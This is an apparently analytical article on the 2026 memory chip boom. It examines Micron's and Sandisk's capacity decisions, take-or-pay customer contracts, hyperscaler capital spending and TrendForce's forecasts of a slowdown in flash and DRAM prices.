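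Saleem argued in July that slow construction in South Korea would hurt the makers in court, but Saleem's evidence seems to help them at least as much. A Taiwanese industry insider expected the foundations at new sites in the country's southwest to take about five years, and the cleanrooms and equipment another three or four. If that is right, even a maker determined to expand there could not do so in time to ease the current shortage.

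The flash maker Sandisk and the hard drive makers Seagate and Western Digital also declined to add capacity, for reasons that applied to each company separately. DRAM makers could likewise have held back without conspiring, though the comparison does not rule out a conspiracy.

The lawsuit could produce better evidence than outsiders have now. In July, TrendForce, citing Tom's Hardware, reported that if the suit survived, the makers could have to hand over internal communications about HBM and their cuts to ordinary DRAM. Those records might show who wrote the customer questions of January 2026 and whether anyone at a rival company had seen them beforehand.

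## Did the restraint last through 2026?

Micron expanded quickly in 2026, while Sandisk remained cautious. Micron doubled its capital spending from the previous fiscal year and planned to nearly double it again. Sandisk almost tripled its revenue but put billions of dollars into share buybacks. Both companies gained customers willing to sign binding multi-year contracts, which make a new factory much less risky. They had mostly lacked such customers in January.

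### Micron doubled its spending

In December 2025, Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 3, 2026. In March it raised the plan to more than $25 billion, while analysts had expected $22.4 billion, according to Bloomberg. In June it raised the plan again, to about $27 billion, according to the call transcript in Platform Aeronaut's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*. It spent $27.4 billion, Cailianshe reports. Micron also kept raising its forecast for industry DRAM shipments, but only slightly.

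| Date | Micron's capex for fiscal 2026 | Forecast growth in industry DRAM shipments, 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2025 | About $20 billion | About 20% | Micron |
| Mar. 2026 | Above $25 billion | Low 20s | Micron |
| June 2026 | About $27 billion | Low to mid 20s | Platform Aeronaut |
| Sept. 2026 | $27.4 billion (actual) | Mid-20s | Cailianshe; 鲍 |

Much of the extra money went into buildings that would produce nothing in 2026. Besides its American projects, Micron started a second cleanroom at Tongluo, a new flash factory in Singapore and an extension of its DRAM factory in Japan. Evertiq reports that the Singapore and Japanese projects should start production in the second half of 2028. The Japanese extension is meant to house newer processes, so it may add fewer wafers than expected for its size.

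Micron's capex doubled, but its revenue grew 3.6-fold, so capex as a share of revenue fell from 37% to 21%. The third-quarter figures below come from Micron (2026).

| Period | Capex | Revenue | Capital intensity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $13.8 billion | $37.4 billion | 37% | Micron; Cailianshe |
| Sept.–Nov. 2025 | $4.5 billion | $13.6 billion | 33% | Micron |
| Dec. 2025–Feb. 2026 | $5.0 billion | $23.9 billion | 21% | Micron |
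| Mar.–May 2026 | $7.1 billion | $41.5 billion | 17% | Micron |
| June–early Sept. 2026 | $10.8 billion | $54.2 billion | 20% | Cailianshe |
| Fiscal 2026 | $27.4 billion | $133.2 billion | 21% | Cailianshe |

Higher prices explain the fall. Micron's DRAM prices rose by roughly 20%, 65%, 62% and 18% in the four quarters of fiscal 2026, to about 3.8 times their level before the increases, and its flash prices rose to almost five times theirs. These figures are approximate because Micron gives ranges such as "mid-60s" and part of each increase came from selling more expensive products. At the prices of a year earlier, Micron's revenue in the last quarter would have been about $13.5 billion instead of $54.2 billion, and its capex would have been about 80% of revenue.

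Micron's falling capital intensity (its capital spending as a share of sales) is poor evidence of caution, because its sales could not support the construction it had under way if prices returned to their 2025 level.

Still, Micron could have afforded to spend more. It spent about 79% of the cash from its operations on capex in fiscal 2025 but only 31% in fiscal 2026, and it ended that year with $73.5 billion in cash and investments. Spending more would have done little to raise output in 2026, because Micron was short of finished cleanrooms.

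Micron expected to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, according to 鲍. That makes more than $50 billion for the year. If quarterly revenue stayed at the $61.5 billion Micron forecast for the first quarter, capital spending would be about 20% of revenue in the first half, so it would no longer lag behind sales.

On the June call, Micron chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra still promised to "remain disciplined". In September he was more direct, saying "We are increasing our investments in technology, products and manufacturing" (24/7 Wall St., *Micron CEO bets fiscal 2027 tops a record 2026, raises capital spending*, 2026).

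Investors also seemed to accept the spending more readily than they had in March, when Micron's shares fell about 6% after it raised its spending plan. In June the shares rose more than 13% in after-hours trading, and in September they barely moved. By then they had gained 273% in 2026, more than any other stock in the Philadelphia index of chip shares. Micron's profits also beat forecasts in June and September, so investors may have been reacting to more than the spending. Still, the gains gave Micron little reason to fear that investors would sell its shares if it added capacity.

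### Sandisk bought back its shares

Sandisk's revenue rose 175% to $20.25 billion in the fiscal year that ended in mid-2026, according to StorageNewsletter (2026). In his January column, Gallagher had expected revenue to grow 44% and capex 18%. If capex did grow 18%, it fell by about 57% as a share of revenue (1.18 / 2.75 ≈ 0.43), compared with the 18% fall implied by Gallagher's figures.

In the following quarter, which ended on October 2, Sandisk had revenue of $11.03 billion and spent $5 billion on its own shares, according to *샌디스크, 1Q 매출 378% 급증…데이터센터가 성장 견인* (박, 2026). The buyback used most of the $5.7 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, and was about 13 times Sandisk's gross capex in the same quarter of 2025. Sandisk could have paid for much more equipment.

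Sandisk shipped more flash. Management attributed about 60% of that quarter's revenue growth to volume and 40% to price, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the October call. Revenue rose 23% from the previous quarter, so bit shipments must have grown by about 13%. Sandisk had planned for only slightly more growth than that, in the mid-to-high teens, over a full year. Denser chips may explain part of the increase, and Sandisk could also have sold from inventory, so the increase does not show that it had added wafers.

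### Samsung and SK Hynix

SK Hynix moved closer to Micron's position. It brought forward construction at Yongin and in August approved two more factories, at a cost of $38 billion. Its rule of keeping capex to a fixed share of sales now limited it much less, because sales had grown so much. If capex is capped at 30% of revenue, a company whose revenue triples can triple its investment too.

Samsung had promised to sharply increase investment in 2026. It could still delay buying equipment for its P5 factory if demand weakened, because it was building the shell first.

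Both companies had avoided long contracts in late 2025. By August 2026 both were expanding their long-term agreements with major customers, 박 reported.

### What the new contracts require

Micron announced its first five-year Strategic Customer Agreement in March. It had signed 16 by June 24, the day before consumers sued the three DRAM makers, and 26 by September 30. The agreements are take-or-pay, so customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they no longer want the chips.

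| | June 24, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Minimum contracted revenue | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |
| Customers' financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Share of Micron's expected revenue through 2030 | About 25% | More than 35% |
| Latest end date | 2030 | 2031 |
| Source | Platform Aeronaut | 鲍 |

The first 16 agreements were with four very large customers, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller ones in the car industry. Fortune (2026) describes the four very large customers as hyperscalers, though Mehrotra said only that the large customers included data center companies. The automotive agreements generally last three years, while the others typically run until the end of 2030. The agreements cover both flash and ordinary DRAM, with HBM for customers that need it.

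The largest agreements set a floor and a ceiling for the price of existing products. In June, Micron put the ceiling at the market price of the second quarter of 2026. Mehrotra told analysts that even at the floor, Micron's gross margin would be well above its peak in any earlier cycle. By September, about three-quarters of the revenue Micron expected from its agreements had a defined pricing formula, usually with both a floor and a ceiling. For the rest, Micron and its customers would regularly renegotiate the price in line with the market. Those customers have promised to buy a certain volume, but Micron could still receive much less for it in a slump.

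The $150 billion is what Micron would receive if customers bought only the minimum volume at the minimum price. S&P Global (2026) describes the equivalent June figure as the minimum that Micron could enforce. Spread over the period to the end of 2030, the $150 billion comes to about $35 billion a year, close to Micron's revenue in fiscal 2025. But that annual amount is about a sixth of Micron's latest quarterly revenue at an annual rate, and less than its planned capital spending for fiscal 2027. On the June call, Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS similarly pointed out that $100 billion over five years was far below Micron's current sales. Micron answered that it expected to earn much more than the minimum.

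Most of the customers' $32 billion in commitments is in cash deposits. Micron can use the money freely and will return most of it in the second half of each agreement. Its chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, said the deposits are not advance payments for chips. They already show on Micron's balance sheet, where long-term liabilities under customer contracts rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in the quarter to early September.

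Sandisk calls its version New Business Model agreements. By April 30, 2026, it had signed five. Three guaranteed it about $42 billion in minimum revenue, and customers had backed the five with more than $11 billion in prepayments and other guarantees, MarketBeat reports. Sandisk announced five more in its next results, three with new customers and two extending earlier deals. In October it told analysts that the agreements covered about half of its supply for fiscal 2027 and two-thirds for 2028, with orders running to 2030.

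Sandisk had largely obtained the longer commitments David Goeckeler wanted in December 2025, when he complained that customers would commit for only three months. Customers had also signed similarly long contracts for hard drives, yet Seagate and Western Digital had still declined to make more. Long contracts make adding capacity safer, but high prices and share buybacks can still make holding back more attractive.

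### How a contract changes the decision to build

The hypothetical $15 billion plant from earlier returns $25 billion if the boom lasts and $5 billion if it fades. Without contracts, a company should wait a year before building if the boom has more than a one-in-three chance of fading.

Suppose take-or-pay contracts raise the plant's return from $5 billion to $12 billion if the boom fades. Building now would then lose $3 billion in that case instead of $10 billion.

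| Chance that the boom fades | Average profit from building now, no contracts | Average profit from building now, with contracts | Average profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6 billion | $7.4 billion | $4 billion |
| 40% | $2 billion | $4.8 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $0 | $3.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 62.5% | –$2.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 70% | –$4 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

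With contracts, waiting is better than building only if the chance that the boom fades is above 62.5%. A company could therefore think the boom will probably end and still do better by building, so Micron did not need to become more optimistic about AI to expand.

A price ceiling offsets part of this benefit. If it lowered the plant's return in a lasting boom from $25 billion to $23 billion, the company should wait if the chance of the boom fading was above 50%. Micron accepted ceilings on much of its contracted volume, so it gave up some possible profit in return for protection against a slump.

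The contracts cannot explain all of Micron's expansion. When Micron added $5 billion to its plan in March, it had signed only one five-year agreement. It was negotiating others, but it was also responding to stronger demand and had just bought the Tongluo plant. The contracts better explain the jump planned for fiscal 2027. On the September call, Murphy said the contracts gave Micron a clear enough view of demand to start new factories, which have especially long lead times.

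### Would the contracts hold in a slump?

Earlier slumps are a poor guide because the old agreements were much weaker. According to 박, Mehrotra told an investor forum in August that "long-term agreement" had been the wrong name for them. They lasted 12 months and did not force customers to buy, so he compared them to a handshake. Robert Soderbery had described the old flash agreements similarly. When demand fell, buyers could in effect renegotiate by ordering less.

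The new contracts have no clause that lets customers leave, according to Mehrotra. A customer that stopped buying would have to break the contract and might lose its deposit. Fortune reports that customers who walk away do not get their money back, but Murphy was less specific on the June call. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked what purpose the deposits served if Micron was going to return them, Murphy said they reflected both sides' commitment to a binding agreement.

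A rough calculation suggests how much protection the deposits offer. Krish Sankar, an analyst at TD Cowen, estimated on the June call that a 64-gigabyte server memory module selling for $1,500 might have a floor price of about $700. He based this on Micron's previous peak margin of about 62%, so the real floor is probably higher. If prices fell by 70%, as they did in 2022 and 2023, the module would sell for $450, and a customer that honored its contract would pay about $250 more than the market price.

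The $32 billion in commitments equals about 21% of the $150 billion in minimum revenue, or roughly $150 per module at a floor price of $700. If a customer lost only its deposit, it would save $100 per module by breaking the contract. The deposits become a stronger deterrent over time. If customers buy evenly over the term and get no money back in the first half, the deposits will cover about 43% of the remaining purchases at the midpoint, or $300 per module. Breaking the contract would then cost $50 more per module than honoring it.

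Micron could also sue for the full amount. But it might hesitate to sue a hyperscaler that it hoped to supply for decades, and the customer would know this. The two sides also still have to agree on prices for new products, such as the DDR6 memory that will replace DDR5, so the customer could demand a discount on those in exchange for taking the old ones. Micron would then earn less than the contract seemed to promise, even though the contract remained in force.

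Most of the customers can probably afford to pay. Sandisk's chief financial officer, Luis Visoso, said in October that 95% of the companies in its agreements had investment-grade credit ratings. Such ratings give some assurance that a customer won't go bankrupt, but less that it won't push hard for better terms.

Whether to build depends on how much of the promised money customers pay. In the plant example, contracts add $7 billion to the return if the boom fades. If customers paid only half of that, the plant would return $8.5 billion in a fade, and the company should wait whenever the chance of a fade was above about 43%. Building would still be more attractive than it was without contracts.

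Contracts also don't remove a surplus. Suppose they cover 35 of every 100 chips Micron sells, and demand falls by 20 chips. If customers take everything they promised to buy, Micron's other sales fall from 65 to 45, or by 31%. Prices outside the contracts would probably fall further than if all buyers had cut back equally. Micron would lose less than in an ordinary slump, but makers with fewer contracts could lose more.

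### Padded orders and Chinese competition

The contracts also help limit hoarding. In early 2026 the DRAM makers were asking customers how many chips they really needed, and those questions are now at issue in the lawsuit. But customers who are hoarding can lie about their needs.

A take-or-pay contract makes over-ordering expensive. A buyer that needs 100 chips but orders 143 would have to pay for all 143 if the maker could deliver them, which becomes more likely once the new factories open. The deposit also ties up the buyer's cash from the start. A company that accepts these terms probably wants most of the chips it orders.

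But a binding order can still be too large if the customer has misjudged its future needs. In October, Goeckeler said customers had underestimated how much flash their systems needed and were ordering again. He may be right that demand was growing. But customers can also become too optimistic together, and suppliers could not tell this from the contracts until customers had more chips than they could use.

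The Chinese DRAM maker CXMT is a risk to the industry's restraint because it has less reason to limit new capacity than Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. It had only about 5% of the market in late 2025, so it loses little on its existing sales when prices fall.

To see how much CXMT could affect the market, suppose it starts with 5% of DRAM units and the industry would otherwise grow by 22% a year, in line with Micron's forecast for 2027 and 2028, as reported by Evertiq.

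| CXMT's output after two years | CXMT | Other makers | Total | Extra supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the industry | 7.4 | 141.4 | 148.8 | – |
| Doubles | 10 | 141.4 | 151.4 | 1.7% |
| Triples | 15 | 141.4 | 156.4 | 5.1% |

If each 1% of extra supply lowers the price by 2.5%, as in the earlier output example, CXMT would lower market prices by about 4% if it doubled its output and by about 13% if it tripled it. Even a tripling would not end a boom in which prices had nearly quadrupled, but it would hurt more if AI demand weakened at the same time. Restrictions on Chinese access to chipmaking technology could also keep CXMT from making the most advanced products.

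Micron's contracts also give it some protection from Chinese competition. A customer that has promised to buy from Micron until 2030 gains little by switching to a cheaper Chinese chip, because it has to pay Micron anyway. CXMT would have to compete for the remaining buyers, and prices for those buyers would fall most in a slump.

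## Had the feared slowdown begun by December 2026?

By early December 2026, the flash market had begun to weaken, but the largest American cloud companies had not cut their spending. They were spending about 40% more than forecast in January and planned to spend even more in 2027. DRAM prices were still rising, though more slowly than in the spring.

### How much depends on a few buyers

HBM and the memory modules used in servers will account for 51% of the DRAM bits produced in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026). Micron's cloud memory unit brought in $13.8 billion in the quarter to May, about four times as much as a year earlier and a third of the company's total revenue.

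Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $730 billion on capex in 2026. TrendForce estimated in August that memory would account for 47% of the major cloud companies' capex that year. If that holds for these four, they will spend about $340 billion on memory, including the memory inside servers they buy. Gartner (2026), another research firm, expected the memory industry's revenue to reach $837 billion, so about 40% of it would come from these four companies. Using TrendForce's higher revenue estimates, the share would be closer to a third.

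A modest cut in server purchases could end the DRAM shortage. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) puts the shortfall at only 1–2% in 2026, far below the 10% gap that the firm's Avril Wu had described in December 2025. High prices had probably closed much of the gap by leading phone and PC makers to buy less. Half of all DRAM goes into servers, so a 4% cut in server purchases would remove a 2% shortfall. A 10% cut would lower total demand by about 5%. If a 1% imbalance moves the price by 2.5%, as in the earlier output example, DRAM prices would then fall by about 13%.

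### Cloud spending passed the January forecast

Gallagher's January column forecast $523 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026. Within weeks, the four companies' own plans totaled more than $640 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans changed.

| Company | Plan for 2026, early in the year | July | October | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | Fitzgerald |
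| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |

By the end of September the four had spent more than $515 billion, almost as much as Gallagher had expected for the whole year. Microsoft lowered its plan in October because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

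Some of the increase paid for higher prices instead of more equipment. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget, equal to about 15% of its October plan, to more expensive memory and chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion*. Meta gave the same reason when it added $10 billion.

Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. But their free cash flow over the past 12 months had fallen to $62 billion, 70% less than a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. In January they could pay for their data centers out of earnings, but to spend $1 trillion in 2027, some of them may need to borrow heavily. Memory makers would then also depend on lenders' willingness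 to fund data centers.

### When memory takes half the budget

In August, TrendForce forecast that the major cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. It expected the share going to DRAM and flash to rise from 47% to 68%. The table below applies these percentages to every $100 the companies spent in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capex | $100 | $198 | $297 |
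| DRAM and flash | – | $93 | $202 |
| Everything else | – | $105 | $95 |

On these figures, the cloud companies would more than double their spending on memory in 2027 and cut their combined spending on processors, buildings, power and networks by 9%.

TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025. A module would then cost about six times as much as in mid-2025 (1.64 × 3.7 ≈ 6.1), and a data center SSD about four and a half times as much.

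By raising prices this much, the makers gave their best customers a reason to care about memory prices. A buyer can ignore the price of memory when it is a small part of a server's cost. If memory is 10% of the cost and its price rises by 10%, a company with a fixed budget can buy about 1% fewer servers. At 47% of the cost, the same rise means 4.5% fewer servers, and at 68% it means 6.4% fewer.

TrendForce said the customers could raise their budgets again to get the AI chips they wanted, or put less memory in each system, for example by using smaller server modules or designing future AI chips with less HBM. Smaller designs are the greater danger for the makers, because a chip designed around less HBM will need less even after prices fall.

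The 68% forecast is hard to believe. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% to data centers. Memory is only one part of a server, so it could not take 68% of the total unless Google changed that split. The forecast also fits poorly with TrendForce's expectation that server shipments would grow by more than 17% in 2027. For both to hold, non-memory spending per server would have to fall by at least 23% (0.906 / 1.17 ≈ 0.77). Deloitte cited more plausible projections of 30% in 2026 and 36% in 2027. Still, TrendForce's calculation shows that the makers can't keep raising prices and selling many more bits unless cloud budgets grow even faster than planned.

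### The signs of a turn

Some Chinese cloud companies began cutting their 2027 orders for server DRAM at the start of the fourth quarter, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), a Japanese account of TrendForce's releases of November 25 and 27. They cut only purchases outside their long-term agreements, and North American companies soon bought the supply they gave up. By the middle of the quarter, the Chinese companies had also cut their 2027 SSD orders because they worried about getting enough GPUs. Extra North American orders did not fully offset the SSD cuts.

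TrendForce found companies throughout the supply chain reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028. They worried that the result of the US midterm elections might slow data center construction and that new US export rules would keep AI chips from Chinese customers. NVIDIA might also change how it helps finance "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. The effect on overall DRAM buying had so far been slight.

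TrendForce predicted in July that DRAM prices would keep climbing in 2027, but in November it expected the increases to shrink each quarter and perhaps stop in the second half of that year. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports the quarterly figures TrendForce gave at an event in Seoul on November 18. The flash forecasts below come from TrendForce's November 19 release, as reported in Ehsan's *Is the Memory Chip Boom Over?* (2026).

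| Period | Conventional DRAM, change from previous quarter | Flash, change from previous quarter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 | Up 10–15% | Up 8–13% | EconoTimes; Ehsan |
| Q1 2027 | Up 5–10% | Flat to down 5% | EconoTimes; Ehsan |
| Q2 2027 | Up 3–8% | Down in every category | EconoTimes; Ehsan |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | Up 0–5% each quarter | – | EconoTimes |
| Q1 2028 | Down | – | すまほん!! |

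On these figures, DRAM prices would rise more slowly but still be 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. TrendForce also described a worse case, in which server makers cut their orders further and companies run down their stocks. DRAM prices would then start to fall in the last quarter of 2027 and drop faster in 2028.

TrendForce lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419 billion for flash, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). The total, $1.57 trillion, was still 87% above its January forecast of $843 billion for 2027, reported in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

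Some flash prices had already started to fall. The average contract price of an older chip used in memory cards and USB drives dropped 8% in November, to $28.20, its first fall in 23 months. That was still about 13 times the $2.18 it had cost in January 2025, when the climb began, and the price of one old consumer chip is a poor guide to the price of the drives that data centers buy. A broader warning was the spot price of a common flash wafer, which had fallen about 20% since mid-October. PC makers had too much stock, and they were buying less flash and choosing cheaper parts.

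Stock analysts were also turning cautious. In late November, Goldman Sachs sharply cut its price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). The bank was worried about 2028, but thought DRAM supply in 2027 might be the tightest in 15 years.

### Why flash may turn before DRAM

TrendForce's *NAND Flash Supply Growth to Outpace Demand in 2027* (2026) puts the 2026 deficit at 4–5% for flash and 1–2% for DRAM. But flash prices are likely to fall about a year before DRAM prices, because flash makers can raise output faster and still depend heavily on phones and laptops.

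Flash makers can increase output by adding more layers of memory cells to each chip and storing four bits in each cell. TrendForce expected the industry's output to grow by 25–30% in 2027 as makers did this and expanded some factories (권, 2026, *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*). This growth requires little money by the industry's current standards. TrendForce expected all flash makers to spend a total of $29.9 billion on capital investment in 2027, or 7% of their forecast revenue, while Micron alone planned to spend more than $50 billion on all its products. Chinese makers were adding capacity faster than the others and would produce almost 19% of the world's flash bits.

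New DRAM factories, by contrast, will contribute little before 2028, and HBM uses up much of the wafer capacity that the makers do add.

Phones and laptops account for nearly 40% of flash demand, and servers for a little more than 40%. TrendForce expected phone production to fall 15–20% in 2026 and laptop shipments to fall about 10%, with further declines in 2027. Phone and laptop makers can also put less storage in each device.

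Suppose flash buyers want 100 units in 2026 and makers supply 95.5. If output grows by 27.5%, makers will supply about 122 units in 2027. If phones and laptops need 38 units, down from 40, and other buyers outside the data center still need 20, server demand would have to rise 60%, from 40 units to 64, to prevent a surplus.

Cloud companies also find it easier to put off buying flash. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that an operator still waiting for GPUs has reason to delay buying the storage that would go with them. The operator might also delay buying DRAM, but in autumn 2026 other buyers were waiting to take any DRAM that became available.

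Flash could still stay scarce. TrendForce thought AI agents, which carry out long tasks and need quick access to a lot of stored data, might increase demand enough to absorb much of the extra supply.

### Record profits and rising DRAM prices

Micron's gross margin reached 87% in the quarter to early September, and the company forecast higher revenue for the following quarter. Its earnings per share had risen from $1.68 to $24.67 in the year to May. The gross margin of its cloud memory unit rose from 58% in the spring of 2025 to 83% a year later.

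Profits like these reflect prices that buyers have already agreed to pay, so they are a poor guide to what comes next. Powerchip earned the industry's highest margin at the end of 2006 and was idling most of its plants a little over two years later. Micron's forecast for the next quarter is more useful, but it only runs to about the end of November.

DRAM prices were better evidence that the shortage continued. The price PC makers paid for a common DDR4 chip rose for the eighth month in a row in November, to a record $28, according to Ehsan. But it rose only 1.8%, after rising 5.8% in October. In late November, American shoppers were paying about $675 on average for a 32-gigabyte set of DDR5 memory, and prices were still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026).

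The makers expected supply to stay tight. Christopher Moore of Micron had predicted a shortage through 2028, and SK Hynix had warned that even its faster construction would not meet demand from AI customers. The makers have the best view of orders, but they also gain the most if customers believe these forecasts.

On December 2, Sandisk's David Goeckeler told investors at a conference not to pay too much attention to spot prices. He said that data centers already made up half of the flash market and would probably reach 60% within a year or two, and that the hyperscalers did not buy on the spot market. Ehsan replies that contract prices tend to follow spot prices after a delay. Both can be right for a while because Sandisk's long-term agreements cover about half of its supply for fiscal 2027, so falling prices would first reduce what it earns on the other half.

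Samsung's talks with Apple are ambiguous evidence of a slowdown. According to EconoTimes, a Korean newspaper reported in mid-November that the two companies were close to a multi-year DRAM contract starting in 2027. Apple would have little reason to want such a contract if it expected memory to be cheap and plentiful soon. But Samsung had avoided long contracts with phone makers a year earlier, when prices were rising fast, so its willingness to sign one now may mean it expects prices to stop rising.

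### Why falling share prices are weak evidence

On December 2, Sandisk's shares were 69% below their record, Western Digital's 57% and Micron's 41%. All three had set their records in June, before Toshiba's expansion in October and TrendForce's gloomier forecasts in November. Micron's shares were still worth more than twice as much as at the start of the year.

A share price depends on profits many years ahead, so it can fall even if nobody changes their forecast of supply or demand for the next two years. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year during a boom, and investors value everything it will earn afterward at $100 billion. If they expect the boom to last four more years, the company is worth $300 billion, ignoring interest. If they come to expect only two, it is worth $200 billion, a third less.

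It is also unclear from the fall why investors changed their minds. They may have feared weaker demand, new factories or Chinese competition, or they may have been selling technology shares of every kind. Seal reported in *Memory, Data Storage Stocks Slide in Tech Selloff* that memory shares dropped in July after Samsung announced a 19-fold rise in profit and forecast further growth. Hard-drive makers' shares fell by as much that day, though their products and customer contracts are different.

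Investors have also changed their minds about the cycle. In January, Bloomberg found that high share prices did not worry them because they thought AI had changed the industry's cyclical nature. By December they were pricing Sandisk as if its best years were nearly over. Chip prices, and the orders buyers sign or cancel, are better evidence of a slowdown than share prices.

### Was the caution reasonable in January?

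Forecasters had recently been wrong about the direction of the market. In July 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) predicted that demand would weaken substantially as businesses grew more cautious about capital spending. In September, TrendForce still expected DRAM contract prices to peak in late 2025 and decline from early 2026. But it soon forecast increases of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026 and then, in *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), 58–63% for the second. TrendForce also raised its forecast for growth in 2026 server shipments from about 4% in late 2025 to 17% by July 2026.

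A maker that had built for the forecasts of mid-2025 would have built too little. But the same errors gave the makers good reason to doubt the optimistic forecasts of January 2026. (They are also a reason to treat TrendForce's forecasts for 2028 with some suspicion.)

By January, a continued shortage in 2026 was fairly certain. But a company building a factory needed to know how much memory customers would want from 2028 on, and few customers had promised to buy anything that far ahead. Sandisk's buyers would mostly commit for only three months, so it had a sound reason to wait, and waiting helped it get the contracts it wanted.

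Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for Seagate and Western Digital. They had orders covering most of the year, extra production lines cost them far less than a chip factory, and their customers were already asking for more. Their decision to hold back makes more sense as a way to protect prices. Micron was raising its spending sharply, so it doesn't need an excuse.

### What the waiting cost

If TrendForce's November forecast is right, a DRAM factory approved in January 2026 would have come too late for the boom. At the pace SK Hynix plans for M17, the new factory's cleanroom would open around May 2028, and the owner would still have to install the equipment. Prices are forecast to start falling a few months before that opening.

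A flash maker with room in an existing building could have moved faster. With the lead times Robert Soderbery described, equipment ordered in January 2026 would have started producing around March 2027, just before the quarter when TrendForce expects prices to fall for every kind of flash. So the makers lost less by waiting in January, which made little difference, than by not investing in the two or three years before.

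Even that loss was small for the makers. Suppose Sandisk had entered the shortage able to make 10% more flash. Because it had 13% of the market, this would have raised the industry's output by 1.3% and, by the earlier rule, lowered the price by about 3%. Sandisk's revenue for the fiscal year to mid-2026 would have been about 6%, or $1.3 billion, higher, before subtracting the cost of the equipment. Under the same rule, a drive maker with 42% of the market would have lost 1.5% of its revenue by making 10% more drives. Nobody knows exactly how sensitive prices were to extra supply, but the larger a maker's market share, the less it gave up by not expanding.

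Spending on share buybacks instead of factories was not always safer for makers. If Sandisk paid an average of half of June's record share price in its $5 billion buyback, the shares it bought had lost 38% of their value by December 2.

Gartner expected buyers to spend $837 billion on memory in 2026, up from $220 billion in 2025. If makers shipped 23% more bits, as TrendForce had forecast, those bits would have cost about $270 billion at 2025 prices. Higher prices and a shift to expensive products such as HBM account for the other roughly $570 billion. AI demand caused much of that increase, and the makers could not have prevented it in 2026. But if they had entered the year with 5% more capacity, prices might have been about 12% lower, and buyers would have saved roughly $100 billion on the same chips.

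The cloud companies paid a large part of this bill, and most of them could afford it. Phone and PC makers were less able to. In January, MS Hwang of Counterpoint predicted to Mims that memory would rise from under 10% of the cost of phones and other gadgets to as much as 30%. Later estimates put its share of phone costs above 30% already. Customers paid more, kept their old devices or accepted lower specifications. GeekRadar notes that selling a laptop at last year's price with half the storage is still a price increase.

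In TrendForce's main forecast, PC makers will pay less for flash during 2027 but more for DRAM until at least the middle of the year. DRAM prices will not start to fall until 2028.
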